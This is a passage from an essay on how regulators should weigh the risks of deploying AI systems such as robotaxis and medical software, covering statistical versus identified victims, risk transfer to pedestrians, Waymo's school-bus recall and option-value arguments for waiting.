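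Another problem arises if the chances only reflect what people know. Suppose one of ten patients will die and nobody knows which. Each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and their total score is 9.5. A test that reveals who will die lowers the total to 9, though the same person dies either way. Stefánsson would prefer to use objective chances partly for this reason, but that choice leaves him with some of Steuwer's difficulty.

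### People who might not exist

Some ex post contractualists accept what Steuwer calls equal treatment for equal statistical loss. This principle treats two options alike if the expected number of deaths is the same and only the spread across possible outcomes differs. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues against it with a forced choice. You must either take one shot at a person using a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is one sixth either way.

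Zameska thinks a contractualist has to destroy the box. Contractualists owe a justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, firing the gun endangers a real person to protect nobody. The argument still seems to favour destroying the box if it might contain 100 people. Zameska accepts that this looks implausible but blames contractualism's ban on adding up claims.

The argument supports giving priority to identified people only when identifying them shows that there is a victim at all. It therefore doesn't help when there are certain to be victims, even if we can't identify them, as is usually the case with cars and cancer screening.

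### Deciding whether to deploy

When a regulator decides whether to deploy a system, the victims are usually statistical whichever option it chooses. Suppose ten million people share the risk equally in the running example. Each has a 10-in-a-million chance of being killed in a year under the status quo and an 8.1-in-a-million chance with the new system. The system improves everyone's prospects, so ex ante contractualists should favour it. Stefánsson should too, because everyone's chance of survival rises. An ex post contractualist expects deaths either way, with equally strong complaints, and so should prefer the option with fewer deaths. The new system has a 70 per cent chance of being that option.

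The preference for identified lives is therefore a weak reason to wait. A critic may still think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, but that objection applies equally whether or not the victims can be identified. The assumption that everyone shares the risk equally matters more, because a system can lower the total risk while raising it for some people.

### Deciding whether to withdraw

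Once a system is in use, the people it kills can be identified. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian named Elaine Herzberg. Her death was the first known of its kind in America and caused public outrage, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Federal investigators found that the probable cause was the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

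Nobody can produce a matching list of people whom driverless cars have saved. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes, but it can't identify the people who would have been hurt. Żuradzki points out that after a mass vaccination there is probably no fact about exactly who would have died without it. The same may be true of traffic, because removing one robotaxi changes the timing of many other journeys.

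People killed by human drivers have names too, but hardly anyone connects their deaths with a decision to keep robotaxis off the road. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects the public to judge each robotaxi crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. That test doesn't count the crashes that robotaxis prevent.

This can lead a regulator to withdraw a good system. In the running example, suppose the system is the better one and kills 60 people in its first year. Without it, 100 people would die each year. A regulator who gave each of those 100 deaths less than 60 per cent of the weight of a named victim's death would still withdraw the system, and 40 more people would die each year.

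Even someone who accepts the moral case for identified lives shouldn't withdraw a system because its past victims are identified. Unlike a trapped miner, they can no longer be saved. Withdrawal affects only future victims, who are statistical whether the system is withdrawn or kept. Past victims' families may be owed an explanation and compensation, and the deaths are evidence about how safe the system is. A crash that reveals an unexpected fault, as Cruise's did when the car moved off with a pedestrian underneath, can justify withdrawal because it changes the estimate of future harm. But if a good system would cause 60 deaths in a year, and this one causes 60, the regulator should become more confident in it.

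Developers can partly correct the imbalance by studying real victims of the status quo. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers to see which victims might have lived. Hospitals can do something similar with the old mammograms of particular women who were later diagnosed with cancer. In the Norwegian study of Transpara, the software gave its highest risk score to about 45 per cent of the interval cancers. A high score doesn't prove that a doctor would have found the cancer in time, but it makes the harm of the existing practice easier to see.

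### A dying patient and an untested system

In medicine, the identified person is often the one who wants the new system. Suppose Ana has an infection that kills 95 per cent of patients. An AI system can design a drug combination for her, but nobody has tested it. There is a 70 per cent chance that the system is good, in which case she has a 63 per cent chance of survival. If it is bad, her chance is 3 per cent. Her overall chance with the system is therefore 45 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under standard treatment.

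Ana has very little to lose, so trying the system improves her prospects as long as the probability that it is good exceeds 1 in 30. In the running example, the threshold was 3 in 7. Even a regulator who distrusts the developer's estimate, or who always assumes the worst plausible probability, could reasonably let her try. If she understands the risk and nobody else bears it, every view described here allows her to try the system.

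In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a comparison between the robotaxi debate and a cancer-drug trial during which people would die of cancer anyway. The comparison leaves out the fact that nobody asks healthy pedestrians whether they accept the risk, and they have a great deal to lose, whereas a dying patient who agrees to join a trial has almost nothing to lose.

The choice becomes harder when helping Ana uses something that other people need. Suppose the only specialists who can run the system for her could instead finish a trial of it. The trial would cut the risk of death for each of 10,000 later patients with a milder infection from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, saving ten lives on average. Treating Ana saves 0.4 of a life on average. The ex ante and ex post views now disagree:

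| View | Ana's claim | Later patients' claim | Choice | Later patients needed to outweigh Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every expected death counts equally | 0.40 | 10 | Trial | 400 |
| Ex ante contractualism | 0.40 | 0.001 | Ana | No number is enough |
| Ex post contractualism | 0.40 | Almost 1 | Trial | About 510 |
| Decreasing value of chances (square root) | 0.45 | 5 | Trial | About 890 |

Ex ante contractualists compare Ana's 40-point gain with the tenth of a point that any one later patient stands to gain, so they choose Ana however many later patients there are. The ex post row uses Steuwer's suggested rule for such cases, which weights the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone suffers the harm. Without the trial, at least one later patient will almost certainly die who would otherwise have lived, so the later patients' strongest complaint has nearly the full weight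 of a death.

Steuwer thinks the priority depends on why the later patients would die. If they have a gene that makes the system's drugs fatal, and the trial would discover it, they are certain to die without the trial, so the trial should come first. If their deaths are a matter of chance, Ana should come first. On Zameska's argument, Ana would have priority only if the disease were so rare that there might be no later patients.

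The ex post answer changes if all the later deaths would happen together. Suppose each later patient's risk is the same as before, but it comes from a one-in-1,000 chance that a software fault kills all 10,000. The trial would find the fault in time. The trial still saves ten lives on average, but the chance that anyone dies without it is now only one in 1,000. The later patients' claim falls from almost 1 to 0.001, so the ex post view now favors Ana. Steuwer used a similar case, in which a gas has a tiny chance of killing everyone in California, to show that ex post contractualists can't both discount complaints in this way and treat equal expected losses equally. This is a serious weakness in a rule for judging AI, because copies of the same software can all fail at once. The other three rows of the table stay the same.

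The difference between ten lives and less than half of one is large, and the ex ante answer is hard to accept here for the same reason as in Francis's case of Ted and the 800 New Yorkers. Favouring Ana would be much easier to defend if there were 600 later patients. A hospital can often avoid the choice by offering the system outside the trial only to dying patients who don't qualify to join, and recording what happens to them. This works as long as treating them doesn't take staff away from the trial and patients who do qualify can't get the system without joining.

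## When total harm falls but some people face more risk

In the running example, the new system lowers expected deaths from 100 a year to 81. The total would be the same if the system made travel much safer for people in vehicles and more dangerous for people on foot:

| | Deaths under the status quo | Expected deaths with the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 51 | −29 |
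| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Everyone | 100 | 81 | −19 |

How unfair this is depends partly on whether the same people both walk and ride. Suppose ten million people share the roads. If they all walk the same amount and ride the same amount, each person's yearly risk of death falls from 10 in a million to 8.1, because the added risk on foot is smaller than the reduction in risk in the car. But if two million people only walk and the other eight million only ride, the walkers' risk rises from 10 in a million to 15, while the riders' risk falls from 10 to about 6.4.

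The 81 people who die also needn't be among the 100 who would have died otherwise. The system causes different crashes in different places, so nearly all of its victims would probably have survived the year without it. This is true even if every group becomes safer. A new speed limit has the same effect, so this isn't enough reason on its own to reject a system. But a victim's family can often say, correctly, that she would be alive if nobody had deployed it.

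### Positive risk balance

The usual standard for driverless cars is a *positive risk balance*, which considers only whether a system causes less total harm than human drivers do. The idea comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a 14-member panel that advised Germany's transport minister and included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its second rule lets regulators license a system only if it promises to cause less harm than human drivers do. Because the rule requires a promise rather than proof, a system that is probably safer but unproven could presumably qualify.

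But the commission didn't think reducing total harm was enough. The same rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. Other rules require cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users and forbid sacrificing people who had no part in creating the danger.

The commission also thought that software designed to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash might be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. On that reasoning, the system in the table is fairly easy to defend if everyone both walks and rides, but much harder if two million people only walk.

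### Koopman and Widen's further conditions

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), safety engineer Koopman and law professor Widen call a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than the status quo, necessary but insufficient. They first want the comparison to be like for like, because a lower total can hide a dangerous computer driver. In their hypothetical example, automated cars have 10 per cent fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Turning on the computer driver makes these cars more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the brakes. Waymo probably doesn't have this problem, since its cars also had far fewer injury claims than the latest human-driven models.

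They also require that the system not transfer risk to vulnerable people, such as pedestrians, children or road workers. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

Koopman and Widen also want computers to almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent for a human driver. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A court doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because he has driven well for 40 years.

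Companies should also follow the industry's own safety engineering standards, even though American law doesn't require carmakers to. These standards explain how to find and reduce hazards without prescribing a technology. This condition is more about evidence than fairness. Although a company can follow a careful process and still build an unsafe car, the condition may be especially useful for an unproven system because a company can meet it before its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

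The remaining conditions concern both unreasonable risks from particular behaviours and wider ethical questions, such as whether companies blame test drivers when the technology fails. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) proposes defining acceptable safety as meeting every such condition, instead of minimising one measure of risk.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman explains why he doesn't want to combine the conditions into a single score. Someone would have to decide whether a pedestrian's death is two or three times as bad as an occupant's. In the table, deployment is better than waiting if pedestrians count double (111 versus 120), but slightly worse if they count triple (141 versus 140).

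Separate conditions don't really avoid this choice. A regulator who refuses any increase in pedestrian deaths, however many other lives the system would save, gives those deaths unlimited weight. Koopman rules out only a "substantive" increase, which is more reasonable, but someone has to decide how large that is.

### Judging each crash by a reasonable driver

As a starting point, Koopman suggests asking of each robotaxi crash whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided severe harm in similar circumstances. The Cruise car that started moving with a pedestrian underneath would clearly fail this test, regardless of the company's average safety record.

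Other crashes are harder to judge. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. One could judge the car only by how well it braked once the child appeared, but Koopman would also ask whether it had already slowed down, since it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

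This test is good at finding faults that don't show up in an average, but it is a poor way to decide whether to deploy, because careless drivers are part of the status quo. Even if a reasonable driver could have prevented all 81 deaths in the running example, the same might be true of most of the 100 deaths under the status quo. The test works better for deciding who should pay for a crash and what needs fixing. Koopman and Widen have proposed a similar liability rule, which would hold a computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible.

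### Kauppinen on who should bear the risk

Much of Koopman's case against transferring risk is a prediction about what the public will accept. The philosopher Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives a moral reason. He imagines three students racing home from a party who jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by swerving onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she shouldn't swerve, even to save three lives at the risk of one, because the students created the danger and the man didn't. He thinks she should swerve if the three were instead marathon runners sent into traffic by misleading signs, because they couldn't have known about the danger.

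He calls the students *liable*, meaning that they have lost their right not to be harmed in this way. People are liable if they voluntarily did something that they could have known might endanger someone, and that they could have avoided without an unreasonable burden. They can be liable even if they don't deserve to be hurt and aren't to blame.

By this standard, someone who uses a well-maintained self-driving car is still slightly liable, because she chose to make the trip. Suppose the car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or fall into a ravine with its user. Kauppinen thinks the programmer should direct most of the risk to the user. Because she is only slightly liable, he suggests the car could choose at random, perhaps with a four in five chance of endangering her rather than the sunbather.

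The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that such a user is merely unlucky, since she did nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear her of blame, but it is still fairer for the person who took the risk to bear the harm. I find this more convincing for car owners than for robotaxi passengers, who don't maintain the car and may have no other good way to travel. The company does more than the passenger to create the risk, but programmers can't make the car shift the physical harm to the company.

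Such emergencies are probably rare. The argument is more relevant to deployment as a reason to care about which group becomes safer. Suppose a system cut pedestrian deaths from 20 to 1 and left deaths in vehicles at 80. The total would be 81, the same as for the system in the table, but all the benefit would go to pedestrians. On Kauppinen's reasoning, that would make it easier to justify than the system in the table.

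Kauppinen doesn't think this rules out driverless cars. He admits that if people's rights were absolute, deployment would have to wait until software could distinguish a reckless runner from a lost one, which might take a long time. He would accept some unjust harm if such cases were rare and the benefits large. As another compromise, he considers having people take over driving in crowded places, although this would probably cause more accidents in total.

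### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a Waymo car drove around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off, and then down its other side.

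NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. A software release in August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in its injury statistics.

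By 24 November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Topka (2025) asked the company on behalf of NHTSA whether it would comply, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo said it wouldn't, because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

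In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had stopped the school-bus violations, because it said most of the reported violations had happened after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Those totals are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement because Austin had already counted 19 a week after Waymo finished the update, so the number of later violations is unclear. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

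At least one later violation involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes the violation, which happened in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

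### Whether a good average excuses a repeated fault

Waymo's overall record is a good reason to keep its cars on the road while it deals with the school-bus problem. But a regulator can act on the problem without taking every car off the road, so the record doesn't justify tolerating it. Even someone who cares only about total harm should want the fault fixed, provided the remedy doesn't cause more harm than it prevents.

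The same reasoning applies to the Austin school district's request. Suppose that in the running example, 2 per cent of trips take place near schools at the start and end of the school day. Not counting deaths from the fault, those trips save about 0.4 lives a year. Suspending them would be worthwhile if the fault were likely to kill more than 0.4 people a year.

This assumes that the drivers who replaced the robotaxis would obey the law. If people drive past stopped buses more often than Waymo's cars do, replacing the cars could put children in more danger. The January incident suggests this is possible, although one bus is very weak evidence. Waymo considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them. The bus in Austin had cameras that record illegal passing, so the school district could compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass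 its buses illegally.

A repeated fault is also evidence about how well the company can fix its cars. A main advantage of software over human drivers is that a single update can correct every car at once. This advantage is smaller if updates don't work, and an update had caused the original fault. The violations after the fix should therefore worry a regulator more than the earlier ones, even if they injured no one.

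### Pedestrians and cyclists in the injury data

There is no sign in the available data that Waymo protects its passengers at the expense of people on foot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92 per cent. Its later figures put the reduction for injury crashes of all kinds at 82 per cent. If the company's figures are right, pedestrians have gained at least as much as other people, unlike in the table.

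That figure comes from Waymo itself and covers only pedestrians. Cyclists need a separate comparison because they face different dangers. For example, they often share a lane with cars, and a passenger may open a door in front of them.

There is much less evidence about deaths. Pedestrians accounted for 7,522 of roughly 40,000 American road deaths in 2022, about a fifth, on the figures Koopman uses. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers. That is five times the distance needed to show the same for road deaths of all kinds.

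The average risk to pedestrians can also hide a higher risk to some of them. Children getting off school buses, for example, are such a small share of the pedestrians robotaxis encounter that even a large increase in their risk might barely change the average.

A group can appear to face more risk for an innocent reason. Koopman and Widen are concerned that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But they acknowledge that the fire department is unusually busy there, which may explain much of the pattern.

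### The reply from total harm

Each added condition takes time to check, and people keep dying under the status quo while the regulator checks it. Suppose a regulator adds five conditions to the positive risk balance, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of delaying the system in the running example by a year. Even if the regulator checks all five at once, there is a 41 per cent chance of a year's delay, so the expected loss is about eight lives.

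Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a regulator tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent level and none is worse off, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to be.

Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's benefits. Koopman defends this position with an extreme example in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept this, but the example combines a huge increase in children's deaths with flagrant lawbreaking and a fault that looks easy to fix. People might judge the system in the table differently if it obeyed the law and nobody knew how to make it safer for pedestrians.

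The status quo is also unfair, because pedestrians already make up a fifth of road deaths though they rarely endanger anyone else. Rejecting the system in the table would spare ten pedestrians a year, but 29 more people would die in vehicles. Some would be child passengers, whose claim to protection is as strong as a pedestrian's even on Kauppinen's view.

A regulator can often do better by restricting the system than by accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose all ten extra pedestrian deaths happen on crowded streets, which account for only a quarter of the lives saved in vehicles. Keeping the system off those streets would return pedestrian deaths to 20 and reduce the total from 81 to about 78, so the condition against transferring risk would save lives overall. If the extra deaths were spread evenly across the city, no such restriction would help, and the regulator would have to decide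 how much more a pedestrian's death should count than a death in a vehicle.

### Compensation and consent

If some people must face more risk, those who benefit can compensate them. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving expected responsibility to move from motorists to manufacturers and operators under product liability rules. Koopman and Widen would also allow ordinary negligence claims, which they consider cheaper and more efficient for routine crashes.

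Compensation can help a family after a death, but it can't restore the life, and it may be unequal. Koopman and Widen mention the concern that people in disadvantaged areas would probably receive less than people elsewhere. If so, companies would have a financial reason to test immature systems in those areas.

Spending the money before anyone is hurt would be better. Suppose a small charge on every ride paid for safer crossings and slower streets that saved ten pedestrians a year. Pedestrian deaths would return to 20, and the total would fall to 71.

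Consent is easier to get from passengers than from everyone else. Kauppinen draws on Scanlon's view that people have a weaker complaint about a risk if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Pedestrians can avoid the risk from robotaxis only by staying away from the streets where robotaxis drive.

A city could decide on its residents' behalf, although Koopman and Widen note that people disagree about whether higher levels of government should be able to overrule local limits, such as a ban on testing in school zones. A majority vote also differs from individual consent, because in the example eight million people who only ride could outvote two million who only walk. Children can't vote, so their protection depends on adults such as the Austin school officials, whose request Waymo turned down.

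## Decisions that cannot be undone and the value of waiting to learn

A regulator can weigh total harm, fairness and consent carefully and still approve a system that turns out to be worse than the status quo. That mistake does less harm if she can withdraw the system when she finds out. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how a decision should change when nobody can reverse it and better information is coming.

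### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development can wait until next year, but the wilderness can't be restored afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Both objected to the common shortcut of replacing uncertain future benefits with their average and picking the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this shortcut leads even a planner who is indifferent to risk to make irreversible decisions too often.

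Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the argument. There are two periods, and at the start of the second the planner learns how much each use of the land is worth. If she has left it wild, she can then choose the better use, so she can expect

E[max(develop, preserve)],

the average of the best outcomes. The shortcut credits her only with

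max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

the better of the two averages. The first figure is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the *option value* of leaving the land alone. Postponing a decision has this value only because the planner learns something in the meantime.

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, illustrates the value of waiting with a project that costs 500, earns 200 immediately and will later earn either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, investing now is worth about 155 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But if the investor can wait one period to learn the outcome and invest only if it is good, the project is worth about 227.

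### Ten years of the running example

Suppose the regulator in the running example plans for ten years, and after one year she will know whether the new system kills 60 people a year or 130. If the system turns out to be worse than the status quo, she will switch back if she can.

| Plan | Deaths if the system is better (0.7) | Deaths if the system is worse (0.3) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
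| Deploy fully, and withdraw after a year if it is worse | 600 | 1,030 | 729 |
| Run a pilot with a tenth of the population, then deploy fully or withdraw | 636 | 1,003 | 746 |
| Wait a year while a separate study finds out, then deploy fully or not at all | 640 | 1,000 | 748 |
| Deploy fully with no way back | 600 | 1,300 | 810 |
| Wait ten years and learn nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

As before, if the regulator can withdraw the system, full deployment leads to fewer expected deaths than the pilot, here by 17. If she can't withdraw it from general use, the pilot leads to 64 fewer. But if waiting would teach her nothing, she should deploy the system even though she can never withdraw it, because the expected deaths are 810 with it and 1,000 without it.

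A regulator who waited a year and learned nothing would then deploy anyway, for a total of 100 + 9 × 81, or 829 expected deaths. Learning the truth during that year lowers the total to the 748 in the third row, so the option value is 81 lives. (This matches the system's expected yearly toll only by coincidence.) The year's delay adds 19 expected deaths, which leaves a net gain of 62 lives compared with irreversible deployment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, insist on keeping these figures separate, because the option value is never negative but the net gain from waiting can be. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead uses the term in its title for the net gain.

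A regulator also needs more confidence before full deployment if she can't withdraw the system. For full deployment to beat the pilot, the probability that the system is better must exceed 0.43 if she can withdraw it and 0.89 if she can't.

These results assume that 100 people a year would continue to die under the status quo, that the regulator can expand or withdraw the system immediately, and that she counts a death in the tenth year the same as one in the first. The strongest assumption is that the pilot's result is always correct. A real pilot of this size would sometimes give the wrong result by chance. If she again expands the system after nine deaths or fewer, and any mistake lasts for the other nine years, the pilot leads to about 781 expected deaths instead of 746. That is still fewer than with irreversible deployment, but the pilot's advantage shrinks by more than half. If the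 pilot took more than about three and a half years to give a clear result, it would have no advantage.

The regulator may also not know whether she could withdraw the system. In that case, full deployment is the better choice only if the chance that she could not withdraw it is below about one in five.

### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

In this calculation, waiting is worthwhile because full deployment is irreversible. Defenders of the precautionary principle sometimes claim more broadly that people should be more careful whenever the science is unsettled, even if they could change course later. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) works out when this broader claim is true.

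They imagine a product that may be toxic and whose harm depends on how much people consume over two periods. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic it is. They ask whether expecting a more informative report should lead people to consume less in the first period.

A more informative report has two opposite effects on how much people hold back now. It will help them choose the right amount later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back. But they will also react more strongly to it, which makes their future less predictable, and cautious people prepare for that by holding back.

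Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's utility function *v*, which measures how much they value each level of consumption. One is risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. The other is prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much extra people save when their future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of learning justifies caution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

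P > 2A.

Economists often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, for which A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x at consumption x. The condition then becomes γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether people meet the condition.

In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the most informative report cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't reverse the build-up of the toxic product, consumption falls below 2. With γ = 2, a more informative report raises first-period consumption if the build-up is reversible.

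Unsettled science is therefore a weak general reason to wait. Gollier and Treich's later article, *Option Value and Precaution*, concludes that the economic basis for a general rule of waiting is weak once it accounts for effects other than irreversibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, though not in all. The condition on prudence concerns attitudes to risk, so a regulator who counts every death equally doesn't need it, and irreversibility can be enough to justify her waiting.

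### A model in which people learn as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger, and if a disaster reveals it, every sector using the technology suffers damage. Some of those sectors can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that there won't be one.

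In this model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger would become apparent if it existed, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the output that the old technology would have produced as well as the damage.

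In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the probability that the new technology has a hidden danger, at 20 per cent. They assume that such a danger would take 20 years on average to appear, that half of the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Sectors that would suffer the least damage adopt first. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

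In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year. Surprisingly, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly. They assume that damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so the potential damage also grows faster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, and a disaster could destroy much of that value, while a short delay loses little of it.

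The effect applies mainly to the most dangerous sectors. With these figures, the formula implies that the safest sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than its output, faster improvement always favours earlier adoption.

The 40- and 60-year figures are a poor guide to systems such as robotaxis. In the illustration, the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting does no harm at first, whereas in the running example it leads to 19 additional deaths in the first year. If the new technology started out more than 25 per cent better than the old one, then under the formula the safest sectors should adopt it immediately.

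Private companies are likely to adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-written disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. One of their remedies is to let companies in low-risk sectors decide when to adopt AI, while temporarily barring its use in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

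### A model in which people learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that they learn only by using it. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

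Being able to reverse adoption favours moving faster. With the death tolls from the running example and two periods of equal length, a regulator who can't learn should deploy if the probability that the system is worse is below 4/7, or 0.57. If deployment would reveal whether the system is worse and she could then withdraw it, that threshold rises to 8/11, or 0.73. She might therefore reasonably deploy a system she thinks is probably worse, because a bad system would do harm for only one period, while a good one would save lives in both.

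When people can't reverse adoption, the result depends on what they would have done without any chance to learn. Gans calls a planner optimistic if she would have adopted AI anyway and pessimistic if she wouldn't. The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption:

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
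| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two models therefore differ in where they assume information comes from. If it arrives with time, a planner can wait for it, but if it comes only from use, someone has to act before anyone can learn. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

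They added that the amount of development needed to learn anything also matters. If a few exploratory wells are enough, the value of learning doesn't justify drilling along the entire coast.

In the running example, the value of a pilot depends on how likely it is to expose a bad system. Suppose nobody can ever withdraw the system from the people who already have it. If a pilot with a tenth of the population is certain to reveal whether the system is bad, expected deaths over ten years are 754. On Gans's assumption, the pilot has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a bad system, and expected deaths are 820, more than the 810 from deploying to everyone immediately. The best plan on that assumption is to start with about 62 per cent of the population, which gives 798 expected deaths.

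Real pilots usually fall between these extremes. Hospitals can test mammogram software on old images before it affects any patient, but those tests can't show how radiologists will work with it. A few thousand robotaxis can show how often common crashes happen, but measuring deaths takes a much larger fleet. Gans argues that laboratory tests of a chatbot for schools may show its direct effects but not how students and teachers adapt to it over several years.

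Even when people can learn about a system only by using it, they don't always need to deploy it widely. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar policy in two steps. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

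### What makes deployment hard to reverse

Neither model includes the reasons people might be unable to undo a decision. For AI systems, there are several possible reasons, some easier to prevent than others.

People may lose the skills they would need to take the work back from an AI system. If a health service stops training radiologists because software reads the images, it can switch the software off in a day but can't replace the radiologists for years. In the running example, suppose the regulator learns after one year that the system is worse and then needs five more years to train enough people. Full deployment would then lead to 774 expected deaths, compared with 746 for the pilot, so the pilot would be the better choice. Keeping some people in regular practice would shorten the delay.

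Users can also come to depend on a system even if they keep their old skills. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools that adopt chatbots may be unable to remove them, even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning. By then, teachers may have redesigned their lessons around the chatbots, and students could probably keep using them at home.

Market power also makes an AI system harder to withdraw. A regulator can suspend one of ten robotaxi companies without much disruption, but suspending the only company in a city that no longer has taxi drivers would leave people stranded. When California barred Waymo from freeways, passengers still had other ways to travel. A dominant company can also use its importance to resist regulation.

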